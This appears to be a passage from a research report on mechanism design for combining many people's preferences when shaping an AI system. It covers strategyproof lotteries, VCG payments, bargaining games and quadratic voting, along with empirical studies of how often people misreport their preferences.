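The 0.66 in the last row is more than any strategyproof rule based only on rankings can guarantee, since Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that such rules can't exceed 0.641. So scores are worth asking for even when honesty is a strict requirement. There may be considerable room for improvement, because their upper limit is 0.94 for all strategyproof rules and 0.75 for those that consult one randomly chosen person.

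A rule with a better guarantee can still do worse for a particular group. In the office, the majority vote between two randomly chosen options does better than any of the lotteries with higher guarantees. Even the mixture with the best guarantee gives a unanimous favorite at most a 76 percent chance of winning, which people may find hard to accept.

People do best by reporting honestly in the quadratic lottery, but they lose very little by reporting carelessly, so the rule gives them little reason to think hard about their answers. If someone's true score for the middle option is u and they report s, their expected loss is (s − u)²/6 multiplied by their chance of being drawn. Ben would lose 0.015 if the system drew him after he had reported 1 instead of 0.7. In the company of 300, his expected loss would be 0.00005.

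Guarantees become much weaker as the number of options, m, increases. The ratio for random dictatorship falls in proportion to 1/m. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improved on this with a rule that picks any option at random three quarters of the time, and otherwise picks at random from one person's top √m options. It guarantees at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best total. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) gives a better mixture. Half the time, Lee's rule works like random dictatorship, and half the time it picks at random from one person's top m^(1/3) options, which lets popular second and third choices win. Its guarantee falls only in proportion to 1/m^(2/3).

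With 1,000 options, the guarantee is about 1 percent of the best total, up to a constant factor. Lee describes the rate as the best possible, but the proof covers only rules that use rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen extend the limit to rules that consult one random person, and they leave open whether a rule that combines several people's scores could do better. These guarantees are too weak to be of much use for choosing among thousands of possible chatbot answers.

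### Charging people for their influence

To see how Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments work, suppose the colleagues value the policies in dollars a month:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Ben | 0 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Chloe | 100 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 100 | 50 |

Policy A has the highest total, so it wins. Without Ada, the other two would have chosen B, which is worth 120 to them. A is worth only 100 to them, so Ada pays the difference of 20. Chloe's payment is calculated the same way. Ben pays nothing because his report didn't change the result.

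If Ben claims that B is worth 100 to him, B wins by 210 to 200. His colleagues then get 110 instead of 200, so he must pay 90 for a policy that is worth 70 to him. In general, a person's value minus their payment equals the group's total value minus an amount that their own report can't affect. Each person therefore wants the option with the highest true total, and can get it by reporting honestly.

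The office can't simply hand the $50 back. If each colleague received a third of it, Ben could gain by raising the value he reports for B to 89. Policy A would still win, but Ada and Chloe would pay $88 between them, and his share would rise from about $17 to about $29.

Groups can also defeat the mechanism. If Ada and Chloe both claim that A is worth 200, neither changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. Ben could do even better by registering two false accounts that each claim C is worth 1,000. C would then win, and neither account would owe anything because the other's claim would have been enough. This would be easy to do in a system that lets anyone sign up online.

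Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several attempts to use such payments in training language models. Sun and colleagues designed payments for training one model on several groups' reward models, while Soumalias, Curry and Seuken studied advertisers who want to influence a model's answers. Payments suit advertisers better than they suit ordinary users, because advertisers already expect to pay for influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical for many real applications.

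To set a charge, developers have to estimate how the model would have differed without one person's data. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated such effects for pairs of people and noted their similarity to Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. When they repeated the calculation on two random halves of each person's choices, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.90 in the kidney data, but only 0.39 for chatbot answers and 0.08 for trolley problems. A charge would add up a person's effects on everyone else, which might average out some of the noise, but people could still reasonably object to paying charges based on such unstable estimates.

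The most serious objection is that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose Ben becomes rich enough to pay five times as much for each policy, while his preferences among the policies stay the same. His values are now 0, 350 and 500, and the totals are 200 for A, 460 for B and 500 for C. Policy C wins, although it is the worst for both his colleagues. Ben pays 200 for a policy he values at 500, so his net gain is 300.

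Nobody has lied, and the mechanism has worked as intended. Fickinger and colleagues make a similar point about systems in which people pay to vote, noting that unequal wealth makes it hard to infer utility from willingness to pay. A budget of tokens, as in Braverman's mechanism, gives everyone the same spending power, but it encourages honesty only if people can also spend their tokens on other decisions.

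### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

Fickinger and colleagues also calculate how much a demonstration must matter to the person who gives it for honesty to be best. Suppose a system learns by watching a worker do her own job, and let β be the weight she puts on her own results, compared with a weight of 1 on what the system does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers, she loses at least β by giving a demonstration that falls short of her best. If the system's behavior can be worth at most M to her, she can't gain more than M by misleading it. So when β is greater than M, honesty is best under any aggregation rule.

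When rewards can take any value, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best action and a worse one. Fickinger and colleagues define M as the largest reward for one step of a task, but in a task with several steps, a lie can change the system's behavior at every step. For the argument to hold there, M must be the largest reward for the whole task.

These conditions are hard to meet. In a small simulated world, the strategic demonstrator became honest only when β was above about 100. For most AI systems, β is likely to be low, because a person demonstrates a task a few times and the system then does it for years. If an accountant cares about how all of a firm's tax returns are prepared, she has much less at stake in the one return she prepares as a demonstration.

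A smaller stake still helps. In the three-person vote described earlier, a stake of β = 1 cut the share of utility functions that can make lying worthwhile from a third to a ninth. The same geometry gives a formula for any stake:

share = 1 / (3(1 + 2β)).

The share is 1 in 63 with β = 10 but nearly a third with β = 0.01, so a token stake has very little effect. The share never reaches zero, because some people like their second choice almost as much as their first and lose almost nothing by switching.

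Fickinger and colleagues argue that the Tay chatbot would not have learned racist remarks if it had read people's work accounts instead of anonymous messages. This is plausible for pranks, although nobody tested it. But people at work also want to please their managers, so they may demonstrate what the managers want to see. Having something at stake encourages honesty only if the stake depends on the person's own preferences about the task.

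Honest demonstrations also reveal only what each person likes best. If two people value three actions at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), neither will demonstrate the second action, which has the highest total value. Fickinger and colleagues describe a system that works alongside people and rewards each person only the first time they choose a given action. People who prefer rewards sooner will choose their favorite first and then the others in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking.

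The system gives an action 1 point for each person who ranks it first, half a point for each who ranks it second, a third of a point for each who ranks it third, and so on. Half the time it draws the final action with odds proportional to the points, and otherwise it picks any action at random. The best possible total is at most √(M log M) times the expected total, up to a constant factor, where M is now the number of actions. For 100 actions, √(M log M) is about 21, so here too the guarantee is weak when there are many options.

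### Which rule suits which setting

| Setting | Rule | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustable quantity, such as time or caution | Median | Single-peaked preferences | Strength of preference |
| A reward model whose features developers can adjust independently | Pessimistic median | Many comparisons from each labeler | Strong views held by a minority |
| Many separate two-way questions, with shifting majorities | Majority vote on each question | Benefits that add up across questions | Strength of preference |
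| Many separate two-way questions, with a permanent minority | Random draw for each question, delivered by one model | Benefits that add up, and features that capture what people care about | Much of the total when opinion is evenly split |
| One decision among three options | Quadratic lottery mixed with random dictatorship | People who will accept a lottery | Certain victory for a unanimous favorite |
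| A few organizations with similar budgets and verified identities | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments | Values in money and no collusion | The payments, which participants can't get back |
| People who train a system by doing their own work | Learning from that work | A personal stake larger than the system's later effect on them | Information about compromises |

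## Designing for equilibrium when stakeholders will not be honest

Rules that make honest reporting each person's best strategy often ignore compromises, and their guarantees are weak when there are many options. A designer can instead let people report whatever serves them and judge a rule by the outcomes of its Nash equilibria. If those outcomes are good, the false reports behind them do little harm.

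### Lies that lead to a market

*Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) studies people who lie about their preferences when goods are being divided. Each person reports a utility function, and the system puts each function on a 0-to-1 scale and picks the division with the highest total. The reports must be concave, so no one can claim to value later units more than earlier ones.

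Sobel proved that when people can lie about their preferences, the division from an equal-income market is always an equilibrium outcome, and he gave conditions under which there are no others. In such a market, everyone has the same amount of play money and buys what they truly want, and prices adjust until the purchases use up exactly what is available. Nobody actually trades, and the market is only a way to describe the division that results from lying.

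Suppose Ada and Ben are dividing 30 hours of the assistant's time and $300 for paid services. Ada's true utility is 0.8 for all the hours and 0.2 for all the money, and Ben's is 0.6 and 0.4. Half of either good is worth half as much to them. Each gets 50 tokens to spend in the market. The prices settle at 2 tokens an hour and 40 tokens for the whole $300.

| | Ada gets | Ben gets | Ada's utility | Ben's utility |
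|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 30 hours | $300 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Equal-income market | 25 hours | 5 hours and $300 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Ada and Ben reach the second row by each claiming that any bundle worth 50 tokens would satisfy them completely, and that a bundle worth less would satisfy them in proportion to its token value. If Ben makes this claim, Ada can't get more than 50 tokens' worth. Suppose the rule gave her a bundle worth 60. Moving a tenth of it to Ben would raise his reported utility by 6/50, or 0.12. Because Ada's report is concave and never exceeds 1, her reported utility would fall by at most 0.1. The total would rise, so the rule would not have chosen the original division. Ada can therefore do no better than her favorite 50-token bundle, which is 25 hours, and Ben faces the same limit. Other 50-token divisions tie with this one, so the outcome also depends on how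 the system breaks ties.

Sobel's 1981 result about equal-income markets covers two bargainers and a class of solutions that includes those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. A different lie supports the market under the product rule. Ada and Ben each claim that their utility rises in proportion to the market price, up to 100 tokens, which amounts to claiming risk neutrality. In *Coalitional Fairness and Distortion of Utilities*, Lahiri (1989) found a similar result for any finite number of people under a family of fair-division rules.

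In this example, lying reduces the pair's true total by less than 3 percent and removes a reason for resentment. With honest reports, Ben would have preferred Ada's 30 hours, worth 0.6 to him, to his own $300. In the market division, he values the two shares equally.

But the result covers only goods that one person can have without everyone else getting them too. Policies A, B and C apply to the whole office, so nobody can buy a share of one. Ada and Ben also need to know the market prices to choose the right lies, and those prices depend on both of their true preferences.

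### Which rules a game can deliver

Implementation theory, a branch of economics, starts with the outcome a designer wants and looks for a game that produces it, whereas Sobel starts with a rule and works out what it produces. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) examines when this is possible if the right outcome depends on preferences that only the individuals know. A game implements a social choice rule if, for every set of true preferences, the game has an equilibrium and every equilibrium gives the outcome the rule would choose.

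The second "every" excludes some very bad equilibria. Suppose Ada, Ben and Chloe all give policy C a score of 1 and the other policies 0. C wins with 3 points, and nobody can change the result alone, because the other two still give C 2 points. These scores are an equilibrium even though C is the worst policy for two of the three.

The economist Eric Maskin showed that a game can implement a rule in Nash equilibrium only if the rule satisfies a condition called Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the rule chooses outcome x. If some people's preferences then change, but nobody starts to prefer another outcome to x that they didn't already prefer, the rule must still choose x.

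In the equilibrium that led to x, no one could have reached an outcome they liked better than x by switching moves. This is still true after the change, so the same moves are still an equilibrium and still lead to x. If the rule no longer selects x, the game fails to implement the rule.

The range-normalized sum fails this test. With the office's original preferences, A wins by 2.0 to 1.8 for B. Now suppose Ada values B at 0.9 instead of 0.6. A is still her favorite, so no policy or lottery is better for her than A, and Maskin monotonicity requires the rule to keep A. But B's total rises to 2.1, so the rule switches to B, as does the equal-variance sum. No game can implement either rule in Nash equilibrium for all preferences, because someone who already gets her favorite outcome has no reason to reveal how much she likes the runner-up.

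*Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) also proves that when two people divide a single good, none of the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the range-normalized sum is Maskin monotonic.

Designers can get around Maskin's condition by having people move in turn. The usual prediction for such games is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which everyone's planned move is best at every point the game could reach. This rules out threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) concluded that three-stage games of this kind can implement almost any rule, even one that violates the condition, when there is at least one good that people consume privately.

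General results like these often rely on strange games. Miyagawa notes that in many of them, each player also names a whole number, and in certain situations whoever names the highest number gets their favorite outcome. Economists have, however, found games for bargaining that people could conceivably play.

### An auction for the right to propose

The economist Hervé Moulin designed one for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in 1984. For two people it works like this:

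1. Each person secretly bids a probability, and the higher bid wins.
2. The winner proposes an outcome.
3. The other person accepts it or takes a gamble. The winning bid is their chance of dictating the outcome, and if the gamble fails, there is no agreement.

Suppose Ada and Ben use this auction to divide 30 hours of the assistant's time. As before, Ada's utility is the square root of her share and Ben is risk-neutral. If Ben wins with a bid of 70 percent, Ada can reject his proposal and take a 70 percent chance of all the hours. She values that gamble as much as getting 49 percent of the hours for certain, so Ben has to offer her 14.7 hours and keeps 15.3. If Ada wins with the same bid, she has to offer Ben 21 hours.

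| Winning bid | Ben's hours if he wins | Ben's hours if Ada wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| 62% | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 70% | 15.3 | 21.0 |

Each of them would rather win the auction at bids below 62 percent and lose it at bids above that, so both bid about 62 percent. Ada gets 11.5 hours and Ben gets 18.5, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for their true preferences, although neither has reported a utility function. The bids serve the same purpose as the 0-to-1 scale because they compare each outcome with a gamble on a person's favorite.

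Miyagawa's game also covers the range-normalized sum. Ada names a utility level for herself and one for Ben, who can accept the pair or substitute any other with the same sum. One player then proposes an outcome and the other responds, with the levels serving as the probabilities in gambles like Moulin's. If the substitute must have the same product instead, the game leads to the Nash solution. Hagiwara (2020), in *Subgame-perfect implementation of bargaining solutions*, found an error in Miyagawa's main theorem and constructed two games that achieve its aim. Samejima (2005), in *A Note on Implementation of Bargaining Solutions*, extended Miyagawa's approach to larger groups.

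Most of these games also require that each person's favorite outcome leave everyone else no better off than disagreement would. This condition holds when people divide hours, but not in the three-person office, because Ada's favorite policy is also Chloe's. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) reports that little is known about bargaining without the condition, apart from a more complicated game for the Nash solution that J. V. Howard published in 1992.

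Goel and Krishnaswamy wanted a game for a different solution, which helps the worst-off person as much as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. Simply extending Moulin's auction didn't work. In their three-person example, the right outcome gives the players utilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. But the second player can win the auction by promising the others 0.6 and 0.65 and claiming a utility of 1 for herself, because no player's threat tests that claim. The third player then gets 0.65, and no one gains from the lost 0.05. Their own game avoids such equilibria, but a full description takes on the order of n² log n rounds for n players, compared with about n for the simpler games. It also doesn't prevent groups of players from colluding.

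### Almost the right outcome

A designer can also get around Maskin's condition by accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Eric Maskin, Nobel Laureate* (2007) lists this approach, called virtual implementation, among the extensions of Maskin's work and credits it to Hitoshi Matsushima and to Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen. Abreu and Sen showed in 1991 that with three or more people, games can approximate almost any rule this way, as closely as the designer likes.

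The office example shows why a little randomness helps. Suppose the system follows the range-normalized sum 97 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three policies at random. Ada is no longer certain to get A, so the designer can offer her a trade that makes B 1 percentage point more likely, A 0.75 points less likely and C 0.25 points less likely. She gives up 0.75 in value for each point of B, so she refuses if she values B at 0.6 and accepts if she values it at 0.9. The designer can therefore learn about this difference from her choice, which would be impossible if A were certain to win.

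However, the trade is worth only 0.0015 to her. A smaller chance of a random draw would bring the result closer to the rule but also make her choice matter less to her. A real person might not bother to think about it.

### What the players have to know

Most of these games assume that the players know each other's preferences, even though the designer doesn't. In Moulin's auction, Ben has to know what Ada would accept. If he believes she is risk-averse when she is risk-neutral, he may win with a bid of 62 percent and offer her 11.5 hours. She will reject the offer and take the gamble, because a 62 percent chance of 30 hours is worth 18.5 hours to her. Ben then gets nothing, and 38 percent of the time Ada gets nothing either.

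The game has removed the false report to the system, but it also gives Ada a new reason to mislead Ben. If she persuades him beforehand that she is risk-neutral, he will bid 50 percent, and she can get 15 hours by bidding the same.

Two people who share an office may know each other well enough for this to work, but thousands of users of an AI system don't. Braverman makes the general point that players may never reach a Nash equilibrium if they are wrong about what others will do, especially when there are many players. Economists have extended Maskin's results to games of incomplete information, where people know only how likely various preferences are, but even that is a lot to assume strangers know about each other.

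Learning by trial and error does not remove the obstacle either. Cabrales and Serrano, in *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, study players who keep switching to moves that would have served them better. Such players reach a rule's outcomes and keep returning to them only if the rule satisfies a close variant of Maskin monotonicity.

### Budgets of influence

A budget requires less knowledge. Everyone gets the same number of points to divide among the questions, so anyone who exaggerates on one question has less influence on the rest.

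If influence rises in proportion to points, a strategic person puts all their points on one question. To prevent this in decisions about public goods, Aanund Hylland and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979 that influence should rise with the square root of the points used. Quadratic voting uses the same formula, so casting x votes on a question takes x² credits.

Suppose the office has three questions to settle: whether the assistant may book travel, answer mail and order supplies without asking. Each person has 81 credits and casts votes in proportion to how much they care:

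| | Travel | Mail | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 for | 8 for | 4 for |
| Ben | 8 against | 4 against | 1 for |
| Chloe | 4 for | 1 against | 8 against |
| Result | 3 against | 3 for | 3 against |

Everyone spends 1 + 16 + 64 = 81 credits and wins the question they care about most. If a win is worth the winner's number of votes in the table, each person gets 8, for a total of 24. Ordinary majority voting would have reversed all three results, and each person would have won the two questions that mattered less to them, for a total of 15.

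The argument for honesty under equal-variance scales applies here too. If vₖ is the value a person places on winning question k and pₖ is the chance that one more vote changes its result, the person does best by casting votes in proportion to pₖvₖ. Voting in proportion to true values is therefore best when every question is equally likely to be close, but not when the person knows which questions are close.

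If Ada knows how her colleagues will vote, she can work out that she needs just over 5 votes to win on mail and just over 7 to win on supplies. She can buy 5.5 and 7.1 votes for about 80.7 credits. She then wins both questions, and her total rises from 8 to 12. Chloe loses all three, and the group's total falls from 24 to 21.

Braverman describes a market that Hylland and Zeckhauser also designed, which assigns items by lottery. Suppose each of the three colleagues needs the assistant for one part of the day. All three value the morning at 1 and the evening at 0. Ada values midday at 0.2, and the other two value it at 0.6. If each has an equal chance of getting every slot, Ada's expected utility is 0.40 and the others' is 0.53.

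In the market, each person has one token to spend on chances of getting a time slot. A guaranteed morning costs 1.875 tokens, a guaranteed midday costs 1.125, and the evening is free. Ada spends her whole token on a 53 percent chance of the morning. Ben and Chloe each buy a 23 percent chance of the morning and a 50 percent chance of midday. Ada's expected utility rises to 0.53, and Ben's and Chloe's do not fall.

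Braverman proves that one can always scale people's utilities so that Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charges produce prices for a market of this kind. Everyone then either gets their favorite item or spends their entire budget. The equal budgets thus supply the common unit that a designer would otherwise have to choose. People can still try to lower an item's price by pretending to want it less. Braverman considers this a real concern when participants are few but expects it to matter little in a large market.

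### Linking many similar decisions

In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein suggested another type of budget, one that rations the reports themselves. It applies to groups that face the same kind of decision many times. If designers know how often people's needs are urgent, they can require everyone to report "urgent" exactly that often.

Suppose Ada and Ben both want the assistant for the same hour every week. The hour is worth 3 to each of them in an urgent week and 1 in an ordinary week. Each has an urgent week half the time, independently of the other. If the system treats every claim as true, both will always say "urgent", and the system can do no better than toss a coin. The hour is then worth 2 on average to whoever gets it. If the system had accurate information, it could give the hour to whoever valued it more, and the average would be 2.5.

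Now suppose each of them must mark exactly 5 of the next 10 weeks as urgent. If Ben's marks are unrelated to Ada's needs, marking a week raises her chance of getting the hour from 25 to 75 percent. The increase is the same for every week, so she does best to mark the weeks that really are urgent. She has to mislabel weeks only when her number of urgent weeks isn't exactly 5. On average, she mislabels about 12 percent of weeks, or 4 percent if each of them must mark 50 of 100 weeks instead.

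Ada doesn't need to know Ben's preferences, a major advantage over the bargaining games. But the designers need to know the right quota. If someone's work is urgent more often than the designers assume, that person will have to report some urgent weeks as ordinary. Ada also has to know her needs for the whole period when she assigns her marks. If she has to decide week by week, she may save marks for emergencies that never come. The method fits a stream of similar requests much better than a single decision about how an AI system should behave.

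### Charging tokens for the effect on others

Braverman's algorithm combines token budgets with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves charges. Participants report their utility functions on any scale they like, and the system then adjusts the outcome over many rounds. In each round:

1. Everyone chooses how much weight to put on their own report.
2. The system moves the current outcome a little in the direction that raises the weighted total.
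3. It works out where the outcome would have moved without each person, and charges that person, in tokens, for the loss they caused the others.

The final result is the average over all rounds. A stakeholder gains nothing by multiplying all their reported utilities by 10, because they could have had the same influence at the same price by choosing a higher weight.

The charges can turn out to be the same as in quadratic voting. Suppose the system limits each move by subtracting half the square of its length from the weighted total, and each person's utility changes at a steady rate near the current outcome. If the others together would move the outcome by S and Ada's weighted report adds a push of a, the outcome moves by S + a. On their own, the others would have reached a weighted total of S²/2. With Ada, they get

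S(S + a) − (S + a)²/2 = S²/2 − a²/2.

She therefore pays a²/2 whatever the others want, so doubling her push quadruples the price.

Braverman's guarantee depends on how well people pace their spending. On a scale from 0 to 1, if a person's result is within ε of the best they could have achieved with their budget, reporting a false utility function could have gained them at most 2ε from the choices they faced. The designer can check this gap after a run, which is useful because Braverman doesn't expect to prove that every run will converge. The guarantee doesn't cover gains from changing those choices, as when someone's behavior in early rounds affects what other people do later.

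Errors in the optimization are another problem. Braverman imagines an auction of goods worth $5 million to 1,000 people. An allocation within 1 percent of the best would be acceptable, but 1 percent is $50,000 and the average purchase is $5,000, so charges with errors that large would be meaningless. Small steps make the calculation easier, because even a complicated function looks simple close up. But people can still form a party that votes as a bloc on shared goals and avoids canceling out its own votes on other issues.

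### How much equilibrium play can cost

The price of anarchy measures the worst damage strategic behavior can do. It is the highest possible total utility divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the office example, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report C as their favorite. C's true total is 1.0 and A's is 2.0, so the price of anarchy is at least 2. If the list also includes a policy that is worth nothing to anyone, a similar equilibrium can elect it, and the ratio becomes infinite. Such equilibria are unlikely if people talk to each other, so the measure can be far too pessimistic about voting.

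The price of anarchy is more informative about assigning items. *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2015) studies n people who each receive one of n items, with each person's values scaled to add up to 1. It proves that every mechanism has a price of anarchy of at least the order of √n. Two well-known lotteries, Random Priority and Probabilistic Serial, match that order. In Random Priority, people choose in a random order. In Probabilistic Serial, everyone accumulates probability of receiving their favorite remaining item at the same rate. Both need only rankings, so asking how strongly people feel doesn't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. Mechanisms that never use chance have a price of anarchy of at least the order of n².

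An example with 100 people shows where the loss comes from. They are in 10 groups of 10, each with its own favorite item. One person in each group values that item at 1 and everything else at 0. The other nine value all 100 items almost equally but like the group's favorite slightly more. The best assignment gives each favorite to the person who values it at 1, for a total of about 10.9. But if the system favored people who claimed to care a lot, the other nine would make the same claim. If all ten have an equal chance of getting the favorite, the total averages about 1.9.

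Equal token budgets don't help here. The nine nearly indifferent people have no later decision to save tokens for, so they would also spend them all on the group's favorite.

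## What studies show about how often people manipulate

Theory can show which false report would benefit a person most under a given rule, but not how many people will look for that report, find it and submit it. False reports are hard to count because researchers have to learn people's true preferences, which those people may have a reason to hide. Most of the good evidence comes from elections, school admissions and course allocation, where unusual circumstances revealed people's true preferences. Studies of AI systems are newer and rely more on simulations.

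### Strategic voters who still vote for their favorite

In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) used data from a Japanese general election to estimate how many voters consider which candidates can win and, separately, how many vote for someone other than their favorite. Earlier studies had not distinguished between the two. They estimated that between 63.4 and 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4 to 4.2 percent of these strategic voters voted for someone other than their favorite. A strategic voter whose favorite is one of the leading candidates has no reason to vote for anyone else.

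Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, used German elections to estimate that about 35 percent of voters abandon a favorite candidate who is out of contention. Each German voter has one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list. If everybody voted sincerely, a hopeless candidate's vote share would rise one for one with their party's list share. If everybody voted tactically, hopeless candidates would get almost nothing, however popular their parties were. The estimate is based on where the actual results fell between these two extremes.

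The two results can be reconciled because they are percentages of different groups. If 10 percent of voters prefer a candidate with no chance and 35 percent of them switch, only 3.5 percent of all votes change. A designer who counted false ballots would conclude that the problem is small, even though many more people were willing to cast one.

These figures are a poor guide to how often people would misreport their preferences to a system that asks for scores. When people can vote for only one candidate, those whose favorite is a front-runner have nothing to gain by lying. If they score each candidate from 0 to 1 instead, they can help their favorite by giving its main rival a 0, even if they think the rival deserves more.

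People also respond to strange incentives if they know about them. Spenkuch's *Please don't vote for me* examines a flaw in the German system that sometimes let a party gain seats by getting fewer votes. In 2005, a candidate's death delayed the election in one district, so its voters knew the results everywhere else, and they also knew about the flaw. A substantial fraction of them voted tactically. But *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) found that neither pure strategy nor the satisfaction of supporting one's favorite could explain the main patterns in German voting. Voters didn't divide neatly into sincere and strategic types either, so a designer can't assume a fixed share of people will always be honest.

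Some groups are better at voting strategically than others. Eggers and Vivyan's *Who votes more strategically?* found that older and richer voters in recent British elections were more strategic than younger and poorer ones. A Canadian study with the same main title found that richer and better-educated voters were more strategic, with smaller differences for women and older people. Many of these groups are also more likely to vote, so a rule that rewards strategy gives them a second advantage.

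However, surveys can mistake other motives for strategy. They suggest that voters desert small parties about as often under proportional representation as in single-winner contests, although they should have less reason to do so under proportional representation. *Strategic voting or confounding?*, by Eggers, Li and Rubenson, attributes this similarity to a flaw that studies of both systems share. The comparisons between rich and poor voters also come from surveys, although the British and Canadian results agree.

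### A course draft that most students manipulated

Harvard Business School gives about 900 students ten elective courses each through a draft. In every round, a computer gives each student the highest course on their list that still has room. The order of students is random in the first round and reverses each round after that. Students waste an early turn if they use it on a course that will still have room later, so they do best by listing popular courses higher, and unpopular ones lower, than they really rank them.

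Budish and Cantillon (2010), in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, could compare students' true and submitted course preferences. In May 2005, a school asked students to name their five favorite courses in a voluntary survey. It then held a trial run and told everyone which courses had filled up and how many times over. In July, 916 students submitted the lists used to assign courses, and 456 of them had also answered the survey.

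Demand for 41 of 83 courses changed significantly between May and July. It fell for 26 of the 47 courses that hadn't filled up in the trial run and rose for none of them. It rose for 7 of the 12 that were at least twice oversubscribed and fell for none. Another survey the following January suggests that students hadn't just learned which courses were good. Demand in that survey differed from the May figures for only 16 percent of courses, and the changes had no systematic relation to popularity. However, the survey had only 163 respondents, which makes changes harder to detect.

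The students were also good at manipulating. About 82 percent submitted lists that passed a test for best responses. The test checks only whether students placed popular courses sensibly relative to unpopular ones, so some of these lists may still have contained mistakes. Most of the other students seem to have changed their minds about a course or misjudged its popularity. For example, some ranked a course too low because the trial run had made it look easy to get into.

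Compared with a draft in which everyone was honest, manipulation left 45 percent of students clearly worse off and only 5.5 percent clearly better off. One percent were indifferent. For the rest, the result depended on how strongly they felt about different courses, which the researchers couldn't tell from their rankings. The students who lost out were mainly those whose favorite courses were popular. They couldn't rank a favorite any higher than first, while other students moved the same course up their lists. The 12 most oversubscribed courses filled up after an average of 2.6 rounds, instead of 3.8 with honest rankings.

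Strategic lists also created waste. A student who ranked a well-liked course too low sometimes lost it and got one that another student would have preferred. Budish and Cantillon found that students could have exchanged about 15 percent of all seats to everyone's benefit, and that 84 percent of students could have taken part in at least one exchange.

The school could have prevented the manipulation by using random serial dictatorship, in which students take turns in a random order and each one picks all ten courses at once. This rule is strategyproof, but it would have made things worse:

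| | Draft with honest lists | Draft with actual lists | Random serial dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favorite course | 83% | 60% | 47% |
| Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is best) | 7.76 | 8.35 | 8.94 |

A student with an early turn fills the last places in her schedule with courses she cares little about, and some of these are other students' favorites. Budish and Cantillon call this callousness. In the draft, she could not choose these courses until the others had made their first picks.

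The last two columns are the important comparison for a designer, because the first assumes that students tell the truth, which the school couldn't make them do. The manipulable rule still did better than the strategyproof alternative, even though most people manipulated it. In the published version of the paper, Budish and Cantillon also designed a new draft that reduces the harm from manipulation. Their results don't show that a manipulable rule would also do better at choosing a single policy for everyone, since callousness arises only when people receive several separate items.

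The trial run gave students the information they needed to manipulate the draft well. Developers who publish running totals of people's ratings would be giving raters similar information.

### False reports that cannot help

Many school systems use deferred acceptance to assign places. Applicants apply to their first choice, each school provisionally holds the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, and those rejected apply to their next choice. No place is final until the end, so applicants lose nothing by trying for their favorite first. This makes the rule strategyproof for them. Under immediate acceptance, also known as the Boston mechanism, places become final in every round, so an applicant rejected by a popular school may find their second choice already full.

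*Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) describes a laboratory treatment in which fewer than 14 percent of participants reported their preferences honestly under immediate acceptance, compared with 72 percent under deferred acceptance. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof, so a false report couldn't help participants, but more than a quarter still gave one. Only half were honest under top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, in which applicants in effect trade their priorities with each other.

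Laboratory experiments have low stakes and give participants little time to learn the rules, but some people also misreport their preferences when neither is true. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied admissions to graduate psychology programs in Israel. Some programs offered places both with and without funding, and applicants could rank the two separately. The funding was prestigious and came with no conditions, and nobody would publish the lists. Even so, 19.5 percent of the lists that included an unfunded place at such a program (137 of 704) ranked it above the funded place or left the funded place out.

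The organizers had told applicants in many ways that honesty was best. There may have been more false lists than the researchers counted, because they could detect only this kind. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, the published version of the study, adds that surveys indicate other kinds were also common.

Applicants whom no program would accept were twice as likely to submit one of these lists. Most of them would never have gotten funding, which limited the damage, but some applicants lost money as a result. *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2017) found that at least 10 percent of college applicants in Hungary in 2013 gave up a free chance at a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars. These mistakes moved waivers from richer students to poorer ones.

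Misunderstanding probably explains much of the misreporting. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries and finds that people misreport more often if they have lower cognitive ability or expect stronger competition. Someone who expects to lose may think an ambitious choice would waste a place on the list. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match* (2018), 399 participants submitted false lists in a paid task where honesty was optimal. Of these, 141 left programs out, including 20 who left out the program worth the most to them. Some people may also leave out a top choice on purpose, to avoid hoping for something they are unlikely to get.

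More information doesn't always lead people to report their preferences truthfully. *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*, a research blog post, describes an experiment in which some lower-ranked students learned that they had been overconfident about their chances. Many of them then misreported their preferences in ways that could only hurt them.

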